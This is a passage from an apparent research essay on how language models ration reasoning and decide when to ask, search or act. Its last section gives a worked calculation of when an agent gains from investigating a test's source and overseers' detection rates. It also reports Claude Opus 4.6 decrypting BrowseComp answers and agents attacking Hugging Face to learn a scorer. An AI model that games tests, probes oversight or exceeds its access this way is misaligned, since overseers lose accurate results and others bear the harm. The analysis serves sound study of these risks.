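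The match does not hold everywhere. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used invented words and found that only o4-mini consistently wrote more on the items that took people longer. Human response times are also a doubtful standard for good rationing, since people waste time too. The comparisons support only the modest claim that both people and models put more effort into harder problems. They don't test whether either adjusts that effort to the stakes or to the time and compute it takes.

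Token counts are also easy to misread when comparing models. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten frontier models on interactive visual puzzles like those websites use to block bots. Models that thought more per attempt succeeded less often, with a correlation of −0.75. Weak models may just struggle for longer, so this doesn't show that thinking hurts. When the researchers raised the effort setting on four of the models, only some improved. They suggest that stronger models may be better at directing their thinking to where it helps. That would be the first sign of good rationing at the frontier, but ten models are too few to settle it.

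### Thinking too long

Models also keep reasoning after it has stopped helping. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) lowered the probability that a small version of DeepSeek R1 would produce words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which often begin another round of checking. Responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter at every level of difficulty, and accuracy hardly changed. The removed tokens had a value of computation (VOC) close to zero, even before subtracting the compute they used. This is what one would expect from a model that had learned to ignore how many tokens it produces.

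More recent models also show diminishing returns. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Moving from high to xhigh effort raised hidden reasoning's share of output cost from 76.7 to 85.5 percent. Such increases often bring only small gains in accuracy, according to the paper. Whether the gain is worth the price depends on the customer, and the model lacks that information unless someone provides it.

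An effort setting is one way to tell a model how much to think, so changing it gives a rough test of the price prediction. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) ran this test on GPT-OSS models. On arithmetic, raising effort from low to high left the average number of tokens almost unchanged. The setting had a larger effect on logic tasks that already needed long reasoning, but token use still varied far more between kinds of task than between effort levels. The paper concludes that the setting works more like an upper limit than a dial, and that training largely determines how much thinking each problem gets.

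I would not count the arithmetic result against the theory.

 

In the stopping-time model, doubling the price of a token shortens the best stopping time by about 0.7τ, a small reduction for easy problems. With the earlier numbers, the best stopping time falls from 69 to 62 tokens for a problem with τ = 10, and from 2,300 to 1,600 for one with τ = 1,000. The theory therefore predicts larger changes on longer tasks. The experiment can't show whether the changes it found were the right size, because nobody knows what price "low" or "high" stands for.

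On some tasks, extra reasoning makes answers worse as well as using more compute. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports a deliberate search for this effect, which is called inverse scaling. Accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks stayed high as reasoning grew longer, so the researchers built five main tasks designed to bring out the problem and added 15 tasks related to safety. They counted a trend as inverse only if accuracy changed by more than 2 percent (with a similar threshold for numerical predictions) and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Because they chose the tasks to provoke failures, the results show that inverse scaling happens, but not how common it is in ordinary use.

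*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports something similar for questions about what one person believes another person believes. More effort made no significant difference on the simpler sets and reduced accuracy on the most complex one, which is close to the opposite of the difficulty prediction. The result also doesn't fit the stopping-time model, in which accuracy always rises with more thinking.

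### Training a model to ration

The obvious remedy is to put the cost of thinking into the training reward. De Sabbata and colleagues did this in 2024 with a formula modeled on the VOC:

$$R(z)=\log \pi(y\mid x,z)-\log \pi(y\mid x)-\gamma\,l(z)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* the right answer, *z* the reasoning, and π the probability the model gives the answer. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning makes the right answer more likely. The last term penalizes the reasoning by γ for each of its *l(z)* tokens. The model wrote four pieces of reasoning for each training question, and the researchers trained it on those that scored above average. They did this for five rounds.

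Unlike a true VOC, this reward can be calculated only when the answer is known and the reasoning is finished. The model itself learns only habits that would have scored well.

The habits did save tokens. Compared with STaR, an earlier method that keeps any reasoning that reaches the right answer, the new reward cut the average length by 23 percent on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and by 32 percent on one with 8 billion, with accuracy as good or slightly better. Rationing well also requires spending less on easy questions than on hard ones, so De Sabbata and colleagues separated questions that the model could answer without reasoning from those it could not. The smaller model wrote 50 percent less on the easy ones, compared with 34 percent less under STaR. For the larger model, both figures were about 36 percent, so it learned to be briefer overall without becoming more selective.

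Penalizing overthinking can also help with inverse scaling. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes models whose accuracy on questions about sound collapsed or wavered when they reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning itself, longer reasoning raised accuracy, which peaked at 76.5 percent. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1 percent with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

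In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to choose between problems, which none of the work above does. Before each problem, the model had to predict whether its solution would take fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512, or choose to skip the problem. The researchers first trained it on examples of good predictions and sensible skips. Then they gave it sets of three math problems with a shared limit of 1,024 tokens, and rewarded it for a problem only if both the answer and the predicted length were right.

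With the hard problems placed early and a limit of 512 tokens, training raised the average score from 0.15 to 0.93 out of 3. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is several hundred times larger, scored 0.49. Some of the improvement probably comes from shorter or better solutions, because training also raised the score from 0.55 to 1.08 when the problems ran from easy to hard, an order in which working straight through does little harm. At 1,024 tokens, the limit used in training, a version trained only for correct answers did slightly better than the one that also learned to predict token use, but it did clearly worse at 512. Learning to make these predictions seems to have helped mainly when the limit was tighter than in training.

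The setting is narrow, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The model sees every problem at the start, must take them in order, and can't try a problem briefly before deciding whether to skip it. Real agents often discover their tasks as they go. Still, the result suggests that models may have failed in the exams because developers had not trained them for this skill, rather than because of a fixed limit on language models.

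### A separate controller

Another approach is to ration thinking in the harness, without changing the model. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's Meta-Reasoning Agent, in which workers write proofs or code and a controller, running on the same model, decides what they should do next. This brings back something like the classical design, with a separate metalevel that outsiders can inspect.

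The controller works in a repeating cycle of four stages:

1. **Assess.** It reads what the workers have just produced and updates a short account of the run, noting for instance that a proof looks sound except for one unchecked step.
2. **Propose.** It lists things that could be done next. The prompt for this stage leaves out the remaining budget, so that expensive ideas are not dismissed too early.
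3. **Evaluate.** It weighs the proposals against the remaining budget and picks one. This is a written judgment about what is worth doing, without any numerical estimate of the VOC.
4. **Dispatch.** It writes the workers' instructions and selects which earlier results they will see, or it stops and submits an answer.

Every model call in the cycle uses the same budget as the workers' calls, so deliberation is worthwhile only if it improves the result more than giving that budget to the workers would. The baseline for comparison, a Direct Control Agent, has the same workers and budget but chooses each action in a single call, given the full history of the run.

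The largest test was ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. With GPT-5.5 and a limit of 1,200 calls, the Meta-Reasoning Agent passed an average of 71.5 percent of the hidden tests, compared with 63.7 percent for direct control and 58.0 percent for Codex, OpenAI's own programming agent. It also scored higher in the other 11 comparisons, which covered three more benchmarks and two more models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the margins were small, with the smallest at 0.4 points.

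At small budgets, the extra deliberation could lower the score overall. With Opus 4.8 and 400 calls on ProgramBench, the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored 56.6 percent, compared with 62.7 percent for direct control. With 1,200 calls, it led by 67.2 percent to 65.3 percent. Horvitz and Breese's point that deciding how to decide uses up resources evidently still applies.

The two systems also used different numbers of calls. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, direct control stopped after about 18 percent of its allowance, or roughly 216 calls, while the Meta-Reasoning Agent used around 90 percent or more. Stopping so early was a mistake if unused calls are worthless. But if each call costs money, the Meta-Reasoning Agent's extra 8 points may or may not justify about five times as many calls, and direct control could be the better rationer. Using more calls also did not always improve the score much. With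 Opus 4.8, direct control doubled its calls from 376 to 768 as its allowance grew, but gained less than 3 points.

Dahal and colleagues did not remove the stages one at a time, so we don't yet know which part of the design helps. One factor may be that the controller judges finished work better than the workers do. When a correct and an incorrect proof were compared, on a set of olympiad proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' confidence in their own answers was higher for the correct proof about 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The controller's verdicts favored the correct proof about 88 percent of the time.

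A controller also needs to judge when to stop, and the Meta-Reasoning Agent did not always do this well. On chess problems it did worse than direct control. In a sample of the runs, the researchers found cases where it already had the right answer and further checking led it to change it.

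## How do language-model agents decide whether to ask, search or act?

Suppose a traveller tells an agent to book a flight to Edinburgh on Tuesday, and there are two, one in the morning and one in the evening. Once the agent has inferred what it can from her message, more thinking won't reveal which one she wants. It can ask her, check her calendar for a clue, or book its best guess.

Under the theory, an agent decides whether to ask, search or act the same way it decides what to compute, by comparing the value of information (VOI) from a question or search with the resources needed to get it.

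### Working out what a question is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this idea into a procedure for language models. The agent first puts a probability on each thing the user might want, and uses these probabilities to find the best action it could take now. It then takes a possible question, simulates the answers, and works out which action would be best after each one. The rest of the calculation is the one for the value of computation (VOC), with the user's answer in place of a computation's result:

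$$\mathrm{NetVOI}(q)=\sum_{y}p(y\mid q,b)\,V(b_y)-V(b)-c$$

Here *b* is the agent's current probabilities, and *V(b)* is the expected result of the best action under them. Each possible answer *y* to question *q* would change the probabilities to *b<sub>y</sub>*, and *c* is the penalty for asking. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, then repeats the calculation with what it has learned. When no question has a positive net value, it acts.

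In the flight example, suppose the agent is 80 percent confident, based on the traveller's past trips, that she wants the morning flight. The tickets are flexible, so a wrong booking would cost her £20 to change. If the agent books the morning flight now, the expected loss is 20 percent of £20, or £4. Asking her would remove that loss, so the question's VOI is £4. But if the interruption is as bad for her as losing £10, the question's net value is −£6, and the agent should book without asking. If the tickets were non-refundable and a mistake cost £400, the expected loss at the same 80 percent confidence would be £80. The question's net value would then be £70, so the agent should ask.

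Many agents instead ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 90 percent, the agent would ask about both tickets, and with 75 percent it would ask about neither. When there are two options and the answer to a question would show which is right, the agent should ask if its confidence is below 1 − *c*/*L*, where *L* is the loss from a mistake. That comes to 50 percent for the flexible ticket and 97.5 percent for the non-refundable one. A threshold can therefore work only if someone recalculates it for each decision, which takes the same information as the VOI rule.

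Another common approach is to ask the question with the highest information gain, meaning the one that most reduces the agent's uncertainty. Suppose the agent also has no idea whether the traveller wants a window or an aisle seat, and that the wrong seat would bother her about as much as losing £5. Asking about the seat gains one bit of information. Asking about the flight gains only 0.72 bits, because the agent already has a fair idea of the answer. An agent that maximises information gain would therefore choose the seat question, worth £2.50, over the flight question, worth £80 if the tickets are non-refundable. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the VOI becomes information gain if the agent's only aim is to be certain about what the user wants.

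### The rule in practice

Dong and colleagues tried their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four kinds of task:

- guessing which of 100 animals the user has in mind, through yes-or-no questions
- diagnosing which of 15 diseases a patient has, with a right answer worth ten times as much as in the animal game
- predicting which of three flights a user will choose, after seeing five of the user's earlier choices
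- buying a product online from a vague request, such as "buy a t-shirt" when the user wants a particular brand, colour and size.

They compared the VOI method with agents that asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, were told to ask when they needed to, or used a confidence threshold. They tried several settings for the fixed number and the threshold, then measured the VOI method against whichever did best. This is a demanding comparison because a developer would not know the best setting in advance.

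The researchers report that the VOI method matched or beat the best baseline in 18 of 20 conditions. That count seems generous, because their tables include at least five comparisons in which a baseline scored higher, though the gap was small in three of them. The largest advantage they report is 1.36 points, for Gemini on the animal and medical tasks combined, at a cost of 0.05 per question. But an appendix gives different scores for what appears to be the same condition, and the advantage there is only 0.26. It is safer to conclude that the VOI method came close to the best baseline in most settings without tuning, while the best threshold and the best number of questions changed with the task and the cost.

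Two dialogues from the study show how stakes affect when the VOI agent stops asking questions. In a medical case, the model was 90 percent confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions. An agent with a 90 percent threshold would have stopped there, with the wrong diagnosis. The VOI agent estimated the VOI of another question at 0.70, far above the 0.05 penalty for asking it, so it continued to a thirteenth question and changed its diagnosis to constipation. In an animal guessing game with the same penalty per question, the VOI agent stopped after eight questions, when it was only 55 percent sure that the animal was an alpaca. The threshold agent asked nine more questions and gave the same correct answer.

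The method depends on probabilities that the model writes down when prompted. Dong and colleagues found them reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases. Errors can lead the agent to ask too many questions, because it picks the question with the highest estimated value, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually an overestimate. This might explain why the method did badly when the penalty for each question was high. With a penalty of 0.20 per question, Gemini scored −0.96 using the VOI rule, while asking nothing scored 0. With accurate estimates, the rule should do at least as well on average as acting at once, since the agent always has that option. A confidently wrong model would ask too few questions, because a question has no value to an agent that is certain it knows the answer.

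### When the user can correct a mistake

Sometimes the easiest way to find out what a person wants is to do something and see if she objects. If the traveller could switch flights for free by sending a one-line message, the agent should book, because correcting a mistake would take her about as much effort as answering a question, and she would have to do it only 20 percent of the time.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose a method, REVOIR, that includes this possibility in its calculation. They tested it on questions with more than one valid reading, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film and television versions. REVOIR keeps five guesses about what the user means, generates five questions it could ask, and simulates the user's answer to each question under each guess. The penalty for asking depends on how many words the user is willing to read and write.

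With a small Llama model and a fairly generous word allowance, REVOIR asked an average of 5.2 questions when its first answer was final. When simulated users could correct it, it asked 2.4 questions and received 1.2 corrections, and its answers were slightly better. For an agent that kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a threshold, allowing corrections raised the combined total of questions and corrections from 3.9 to 11.9. REVOIR's combined total also rose at the smallest word allowance, but only slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

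REVOIR did not improve the answers much. When answers were final, a model that replied immediately scored 0.49, and one that had seen the reference answer scored 0.62. REVOIR scored 0.55 at the same generous allowance. ReAct, a standard method in which the model alternates written reasoning with actions, scored 0.54 while asking fewer questions and using about an eighth of the tokens. Calculating the VOI takes a lot of simulation, but REVOIR doesn't count this computation and gives tokens almost no weight compared with the user's time. That may be reasonable when the user is a busy doctor, but it's harder to justify for film trivia.

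The gains were larger in a simulated kitchen, where agents had to do jobs such as preparing an omelette for a user with unstated preferences, like non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 percent of the preferences of new users and 59 percent for users whose profiles were among its examples. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. The examples account for roughly half of REVOIR's lead. Without them, REVOIR satisfied 50 to 52 percent, about the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions.

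The users in these tests were simulations, which may not behave like people. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people read recorded conversations from the film-trivia tasks and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. People agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but in only 8 of the 18 cases where the simulated user was dissatisfied. Real users might therefore accept some answers that the simulation would correct. The method still worked when simulated users gave unhelpful replies, such as "whatever you think is right", to a fifth of its questions.

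Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They trained a small model with simulated users and then tested it with real ones. In training, they hid some of the details in image descriptions and rewarded the model for the share of these it recovered by asking questions. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained model helped users match a reference image more closely than the untrained one did, with fewer questions and in less time. The skill transferred from simulated users to people, at least for a task in which a mistake does little harm.

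### Looking instead of asking

Anthropic distinguishes information that an agent can find through its own research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can answer. The line isn't always clear, because a user's calendar can be good evidence of which flight they want. The VOI rule doesn't depend on this distinction, because it can compare searches and questions by the time and effort each takes and the chance that each gives a useful answer.

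Suppose that checking the traveller's calendar costs £1 in tokens and delay, and has a 70 percent chance of finding an entry that shows which flight she needs. The table gives the expected cost of each plan, including the cost of mistakes.

| Plan | Flexible ticket | Non-refundable ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Book the morning flight now | £4.00 | £80.00 |
| Ask, then book | £10.00 | £10.00 |
| Check the calendar, then book | £2.20 | £25.00 |
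| Check the calendar, ask if that settles nothing, then book | £4.00 | £4.00 |

The agent should check the calendar for both tickets. It should then book the flexible one without asking, and ask about the non-refundable one only if necessary. But the methods in both studies look just one step ahead, so asking (£10) beats searching (£25), and the agent would interrupt the traveller even though her calendar would probably have given the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues accept that REVOIR has this limitation. Looking further ahead means simulating every possible reply at each step, and the amount of computation grows quickly.

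The same calculation identifies needless tool calls, such as checking the calendar a second time, or looking up the weather in Edinburgh when the traveller will go whatever the forecast. The opposite mistake is to deliberate about something that would be quicker to check. A programming agent might reason for several pages about what a function returns when it could run the function in a second.

Agents can also plan too much. Agents built on ReAct reason before every action, but *Learning When to Plan* (2025) found that agents did better when they planned only some of the time than when they planned before every action or never planned. Too much planning made their behaviour unstable. The researchers then trained agents to choose when to plan, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning, so models seem able to learn this skill too.

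Trying an action can also serve as a search. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent attempts a tool call, and if the call fails because information is missing, a separate component asks the user for it. The failure shows that a question is needed and roughly what it should be about. This works well when a failed call has no lasting effects, but it would work poorly for mistakes that can't be undone, such as buying a non-refundable ticket for the wrong flight.

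### Do agents ask at the right time?

Acting first can also make an answer less useful, because the agent may already have done work that depends on it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving agents incomplete instructions and supplying the missing part at fixed points during the job. On one set of tool-use tasks, the study counted how often at least one of three attempts succeeded when the original instructions left the goal unclear.

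| When the agent learned the goal | Success |
|---|---|
| From the start | 80% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 70% | 39% |
| Never | 40% |

Information about which data to use lost its value more gradually. Agents that received it 90 percent of the way through did worse than agents that never received it (25 percent against 33 percent), though the samples are small enough that this could be chance.

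The researchers also let three models decide whether to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, their first question came on average 43 and 50 percent of the way through, respectively, by which time learning the goal would have lost most of its value. Gulati and colleagues' description of GPT-5.2 as an over-clarifier is doubtful. Its questions seem to have been late more than excessive, since every task had something missing and only some could be done properly without it.

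How often an agent asks questions is weak evidence of whether it asks them in the right cases. *CLEAT* (2026) compared several methods and found that some produced questions about vague instructions equally often but differed considerably in how well they distinguished vague instructions from complete ones.

An agent may fail to ask for information because it hasn't noticed that anything is missing, or it may notice and carry on anyway. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the task description with an unreadable placeholder and gave the agents the option of requesting information. In some responses, the model wrote that it did not know what the task was, then took an action anyway, although a question could hardly have been more useful. Better estimates of uncertainty would not have helped in these cases, because the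 model had already recognised its uncertainty and still did not ask.

More reasoning does not reliably make agents ask for clarification when they need it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran a ReAct agent based on GPT-5.4-mini at five effort levels. Above the low level, it rarely asked for clarification, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models use the extra tokens to compose a better answer instead of considering whether they need to ask. This would make sense if training had mostly rewarded models for answering questions that needed no clarification.

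Asking less can be sensible, though. With more reasoning, Gemini tended to give long answers that covered several readings of a question, such as a list of every actor who had played Santa in the story. These answers scored higher than those of any method that asked questions, partly because the scoring did not penalise length. An agent that can cover every possibility in one answer doesn't need to ask which one the user meant, but an agent booking a flight has to pick one.

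In the experiments in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), prompting models to clarify was not enough. The models either asked about every query or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information. Li, Wu and Meng therefore trained models with separate rewards for deciding when to ask and for asking useful questions. The first reward depended on whether the model asked about ambiguous queries and answered clear ones, and the second on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer.

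Agents also have to learn which questions matter in a given field. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 700 software tasks with incomplete descriptions. Details of the error were most strongly associated with success, followed by details of the implementation, while general statements of the goal mattered less. A programming agent would therefore often do better to ask first about the error than about what the user hopes to achieve.

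### What happens in real use

The largest set of observations comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller.

This is roughly what the VOI rule predicts, because complex tasks usually involve more uncertainty and more work that a wrong assumption could spoil. But a simple habit of asking whenever a request looks complicated would produce the same pattern. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare tasks with similar complexity but different stakes. Stakes don't always rise with complexity, since a one-line command can delete a customer database and an elaborate hobby project may put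 almost nothing at risk. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude presents a plan for approval before starting, may affect the figures. Claude itself classified how complex the tasks were and why work stopped.

Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). It stopped to clarify a vague request 13 percent of the time and to get approval before an action 11 percent of the time. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). Perhaps Claude should have asked first in some of these cases, while in others it may have been right to go ahead because the user could easily step in. The data aren't enough to tell which cases are which.

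More experienced users of Claude Code rely more on correcting it as it works. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for the most experienced users. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. By REVOIR's reasoning, an agent should ask more questions when the user is about to leave it running for an hour than when somebody is watching and ready to correct it.

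### Who sets the price of a question?

The rule determines how often an agent should ask only once someone has set a penalty for using the user's attention. Dong and colleagues chose the penalty in their experiments and made it the same for every question. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, and a tenth question is surely more annoying than a first. REVOIR derives the penalty from the user's word allowance. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the allowance fourfold, the number of questions per conversation rose from 1.9 to 5.6, while the answer score rose only from 0.537 to 0.553. Forecasting how often such an agent will ask therefore requires knowing the penalty for questions, much as forecasting how long a model will think requires knowing the penalty for each token.

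Most deployed agents have no explicit rule for how much to avoid interrupting the user. Developers set this implicitly through what they reward. Anthropic, for instance, constructs ambiguous situations during training and reinforces Claude's choice to pause rather than assume. A company that rewarded agents for finishing jobs without interruption would get an agent that asked less, even if both companies' models made the same predictions about what users wanted.

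The person who answers an agent's question may not be the person harmed by its mistake. If an agent sends the wrong message to a firm's customers, the customers bear some of the harm, but only the employee supervising the agent has to answer its questions. An agent that considers only the effects on the employee will ask less often than the customers would want. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Asking before each of these would add few interruptions, provided the agent could recognise them in advance.

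## Will agents turn their thinking to questions that serve their goals?

An agent that asks a traveller which flight she wants is looking for a fact that affects whether it will succeed. Other facts also affect its success, including some that nobody has asked it to look into. A programming agent, for example, will do better if it knows which tests somebody will run on its code, how much of its token budget remains, and whether anyone will read what it writes. Such questions are instrumentally useful, meaning that their answers help an agent reach its goal. If agents choose what to think about based on how valuable it is, we should expect them to take up these questions unprompted.

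### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent has a goal, such as finishing the task or getting a high score.
2. It chooses what to think about and look up, at least roughly, by how much this should improve its result, minus the cost.
3. Its result depends on facts outside the task as written, including how somebody will score the work, who can stop the agent, and what money, computing power or access it could gain.
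4. Learning some of these facts would change what the agent does, and would improve its expected result by more than the learning costs.

If all four hold, the agent will study those facts, even without curiosity or any hostility toward the people it works for. The rule for the value of computation (VOC) applies to questions in the prompt the same way it applies to any others.

The third premise is nearly always true, but the fourth often fails, because information has value only when it can change a decision. An agent gains nothing by identifying the person who could switch it off if it has no way to influence that person. We should therefore expect agents to take an interest in oversight and resources only where they could use what they learned, which will happen more often as they get more tools. The second premise is also doubtful for current systems, because models that can't tell which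 exam questions are worth using tokens on may be just as bad at judging whether to investigate who set the exam.

This is related to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into a general thesis in 2012. An agent that proves theorems and one that sells shoes could both benefit from more computing power, and neither can do its job if it is switched off. They would also share some questions, such as how much time they have and how someone will judge their work.

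An agent can wonder about resources in a few tokens, but acquiring them takes an opportunity and usually some risk. So we should expect agents to think about resources and oversight much more often than they act on those thoughts. Such thoughts are also weak evidence of bad intentions on their own. A good builder finds out what the inspector will check, and an agent that wonders about hidden tests may write more careful code as a result.

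### A worked case

Suppose that passing a test is worth 100 to an agent, and that it subtracts 5 for the effort of each line of inquiry. After the agent has worked on a problem for a while, another round of direct work would raise its chance of passing by only 2 percentage points. That is worth 2, so the net value is −3. Asking where the task came from might reveal that it belongs to a published test, which would raise the chance by 10 points. The net value is then +5, so an agent that follows the rule will leave the problem and investigate its source.

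A second agent has the same abilities and estimates but places no value on answers obtained outside the task's intent. It would lose 5 by pursuing the inquiry and gain nothing.

| Next step | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| More direct work | −3 | −3 |
| Ask where the task came from | +5 | −5 |
| Stop and report failure | 0 | 0 |

The second agent should stop and admit that it couldn't find the answer. A prediction based only on the two agents' abilities would be wrong about at least one of them. An agent in between might value an unintended pass at a fraction *w* of an ordinary one. The inquiry then has a net value of 10*w* − 5, so the agent will investigate whenever *w* is above one half.

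Fear of getting caught can also deter the first agent, but it gives that agent a reason to ask how likely anyone is to check. Suppose that overseers detect a quarter of unintended passes, and that the agent loses 100 each time instead of gaining 100. An unintended pass is then worth 50 on average, the extra 10 points of probability are worth 5, and the inquiry nets zero. Now suppose the agent thinks the detection rate is equally likely to be zero or 50 percent. The inquiry nets +5 if the rate is zero and −5 if it is 50 percent. If the agent found out the rate first, it could go ahead only if the rate is zero, and would gain 2.5 on average. That gain is the value of information (VOI) about oversight, which the penalty has made instrumentally useful to the first agent but which is worth nothing to the second.

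The rule also implies when an agent should look into the task's source. If successive rounds of direct work add 20, 14, 9, 5 and 2 points, their net values are 15, 9, 4, 0 and −3. Looking into the source, at +5, becomes the best option after the second round, even though a third round of direct work would still add a net 4 points. An agent that waited until everything else had failed would seem to be breaking the rule, but it might be following it if each failure raised its estimate of what it would gain by looking into the source. Failure could raise that estimate because a question that hundreds of searches have failed to answer is more likely than most to have come from a test.

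### Is such thinking too expensive to survive training?

The main counterargument is that an agent that thinks about graders and overseers has less computation left for its task, so training should remove the habit. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the most detailed estimate of this loss in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He considers a narrower and more alarming case, asking how likely training is to produce "schemers", models that perform well in training in order to gain power later.

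A schemer has to do reasoning that other models can skip. It must work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal, and keep checking whether to try to escape human control yet, while its overseers try to trick it into revealing itself. If it also sabotages its work, it has to hide the sabotage. Carlsmith compares this to a murder investigation, in which an innocent suspect can just remember what he did that night, while the murderer has to make up a story and keep its details consistent.

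Carlsmith estimates how much computation the first of these tasks takes by imagining a network that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, and the network does nothing towards its reward until it has finished, the decision uses about 0.1 percent of its computation. He compares this with the parameters a schemer might save by having a simpler goal. A model needs at most 0.0001 percent of its parameters, by his estimate, to represent a more complicated goal such as honesty. The extra reasoning therefore seems to matter more than the saving, which is one reason training might not favor schemers.

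Carlsmith calls this calculation "very initial and hazy". A model that could reason about its situation while working on the task, or remember its conclusion from one step to the next, would lose less. Training would also have to be strict enough for a difference of 0.1 percent to affect the result. He writes that in a looser training process, accidents such as when the developers happened to stop could easily outweigh such differences.

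Carlsmith based the estimate on a network that answers in a single pass, but we can do a similar calculation for a reasoning model. In the stopping-time model, a right answer added 1 to the reward and each token subtracted 0.0001. A 50-token thought about the grader therefore reduces the reward by 0.005, and is worth having if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than half a percentage point. If developers reward only right answers and ignore length, the thought doesn't have to meet that threshold.

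Unlike most of a schemer's private reasoning, thoughts about the grader can raise the score. A schemer that works out its long-term plans does no better on the task than a model that simply wants a high score, so pressure for efficiency discourages that planning. But a model that correctly guesses what the grader will check may get more reward as a result, and training will then strengthen the habit. Carlsmith's argument is therefore a reason to expect training to reduce thoughts about distant goals, but a much weaker reason to expect it to remove thoughts about the grader. Training would remove those mainly where the grader measured exactly what the user wanted, because modelling the grader would then not help the model beyond doing the work itself.

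Carlsmith also offers a more speculative argument, on which he puts little weight. He imagines two equally clever people who stack bricks for a million years, one because they love it and the other for a payment at the end. He expects the first to be better at it, because they will have developed tastes and rules of thumb about bricks. Similarly, a model with good programming habits might outperform one that has to derive each choice from a theory of what the grader wants.

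Developers could discourage such thinking by giving models less time or computation, although this is cruder than forbidding particular topics. Carlsmith notes that developers can't cut these too far, because that would also make the models less capable.

### A search that became a study of the test

BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. In March 2026, Anthropic described running Claude Opus 4.6 on the test in a harness with several agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that in two of 1,266 tasks, the model worked out that it was taking a test, identified which one, and obtained the protected answers.

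In one case the model first used about 30 million tokens on an ordinary search in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it began to examine the question itself and took the oddly specific wording as a sign that somebody had made the question up. It considered several explanations, including that the question had no answer and was meant to test whether an AI would admit it couldn't find one. Then it went through known tests until it found the right one. In one of the two cases it confirmed the answer with a normal web search before submitting it, and in the other it submitted the answer directly.

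Opus 4.6 tried the same approach in 16 other tasks and failed for technical reasons. In four cases, it stopped looking for the answer and searched only for the test, and it never gave a usable reply. The model seems to have rationed its effort poorly, since it continued an inquiry that was making no progress.

Anthropic does not consider the behaviour an alignment failure, because nobody had told the model to limit its search. That is a fair point about blame, but the case still matters because the model behaved like the first agent in the worked case. Most people would see that the questions were meant to test searching. The model either didn't see this or didn't treat it as a reason to value the answers less.

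The behaviour was also rare, even among hard questions. Opus 4.6's corrected score with several agents was 86.57 percent, so it got about 170 questions wrong, but it went looking for the test in only 18 tasks. Repeated failure alone can't be enough to make the model do this, unless most of the other searches ended much sooner.

The Decoder gives rates of 0.87 percent with several agents and 0.24 percent with one, which match 11 and 3 tasks out of 1,266. Anthropic lists the same numbers of unintended solutions in its corrections to the model's system card, a document that describes a new model and its safety tests. The rates therefore probably include every unintended solution, not just those in which the model identified the test. When Anthropic reran the 11 problems without the leaked answers, the model still got 8 right.

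METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a far more serious incident in which agents also took an interest in scoring. In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

### How often do models think about graders?

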